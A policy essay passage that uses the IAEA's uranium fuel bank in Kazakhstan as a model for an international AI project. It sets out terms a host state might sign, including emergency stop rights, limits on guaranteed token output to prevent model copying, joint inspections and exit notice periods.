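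Kazakhstan has agreed to host a strategic asset that it doesn't control, though it is neither small nor formally neutral. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a reserve of uranium fuel that a Kazakh company stores, under national safety rules, at a metalworks in the east of the country. The IAEA can sell the fuel to a member state that has lost its normal supply for political or other exceptional reasons.

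The IAEA's board approved the reserve in December 2010. Kazakhstan signed the host agreement in August 2015, and the first uranium arrived in October 2019. The reserve holds about 90 tonnes, enough to power a large city for three years. Donors, including the United States, the European Union and a fund backed by the investor Warren Buffett, promised about $150 million.

Kazakhstan gave up little to get this. It is the world's largest uranium producer and had no nuclear power station to fuel when it signed. The uranium is not enriched enough for a bomb, and nobody could secretly copy it. In return, the country strengthened its reputation for disarmament, which it had earned by giving up its Soviet nuclear weapons in the 1990s. The case shows that a state will accept foreign ownership of a sensitive asset on its soil when seizing the asset would gain it almost nothing. An encrypted spare copy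 of the weights comes closest to meeting that condition.

### Terms a host might sign

A host state has good reasons to want some control. If a model began helping criminals attack hospitals, the host's ministers would need to stop it that night, without waiting for eight other governments. In a power shortage, they would have to decide whether to supply the data centre or people's homes. The host's voters can remove these ministers but have no such power over the foreign officials who hold the keys.

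An agreement could meet the safety concern by letting the host stop the machines at any time but not use or copy the model. Restarting them would require the usual number of custodians. If the stop lasted more than, say, 30 days, the other members could move the work abroad and the host would have to let the machines leave. This arrangement would protect a finished model better than one still in training.

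A host that depends on the model will also want to be sure that foreigners can't suddenly switch it off. The custodians could promise to keep the model running for 90 days in any dispute, but the promise should cover only a fixed amount of work for hospitals and other essential services, and exclude research on new models. If it covered all existing services at the earlier illustrative rate of 864 billion tokens a day, a hostile host would get about 78 trillion tokens of answers, more than enough to train a copy.

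Joint inspection could reassure both the host and the other member states. Since the early 1990s, Argentina and Brazil have run a joint agency in which Brazilian inspectors check Argentine nuclear sites and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. In an AI project, teams from the host and at least two other member states could test models and examine safety records together, without needing access to the weights. If the host's inspectors found a danger, inspectors from other countries would have seen the same evidence, so it would be harder for the host to stage a false emergency.

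To answer the objection about voters, the host's parliament could approve the agreement for a fixed term, perhaps ten years, and later vote on renewal. The host could also leave early by giving notice, and the notice period should depend on how long each part of the project takes to move. Moving the weights takes only hours if the host has promised not to block their export, moving researchers and their families takes months, and replacing a large campus may take more than two years. The agreement should not copy the Saudi draft law's power to end a hub on national-security grounds.

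These terms would help mainly with a government that wanted to change the arrangement but still obeyed the law, because a government that had already decided to seize the project would not give notice. In most years, most hosts are more likely to seek legal changes than to seize the project.
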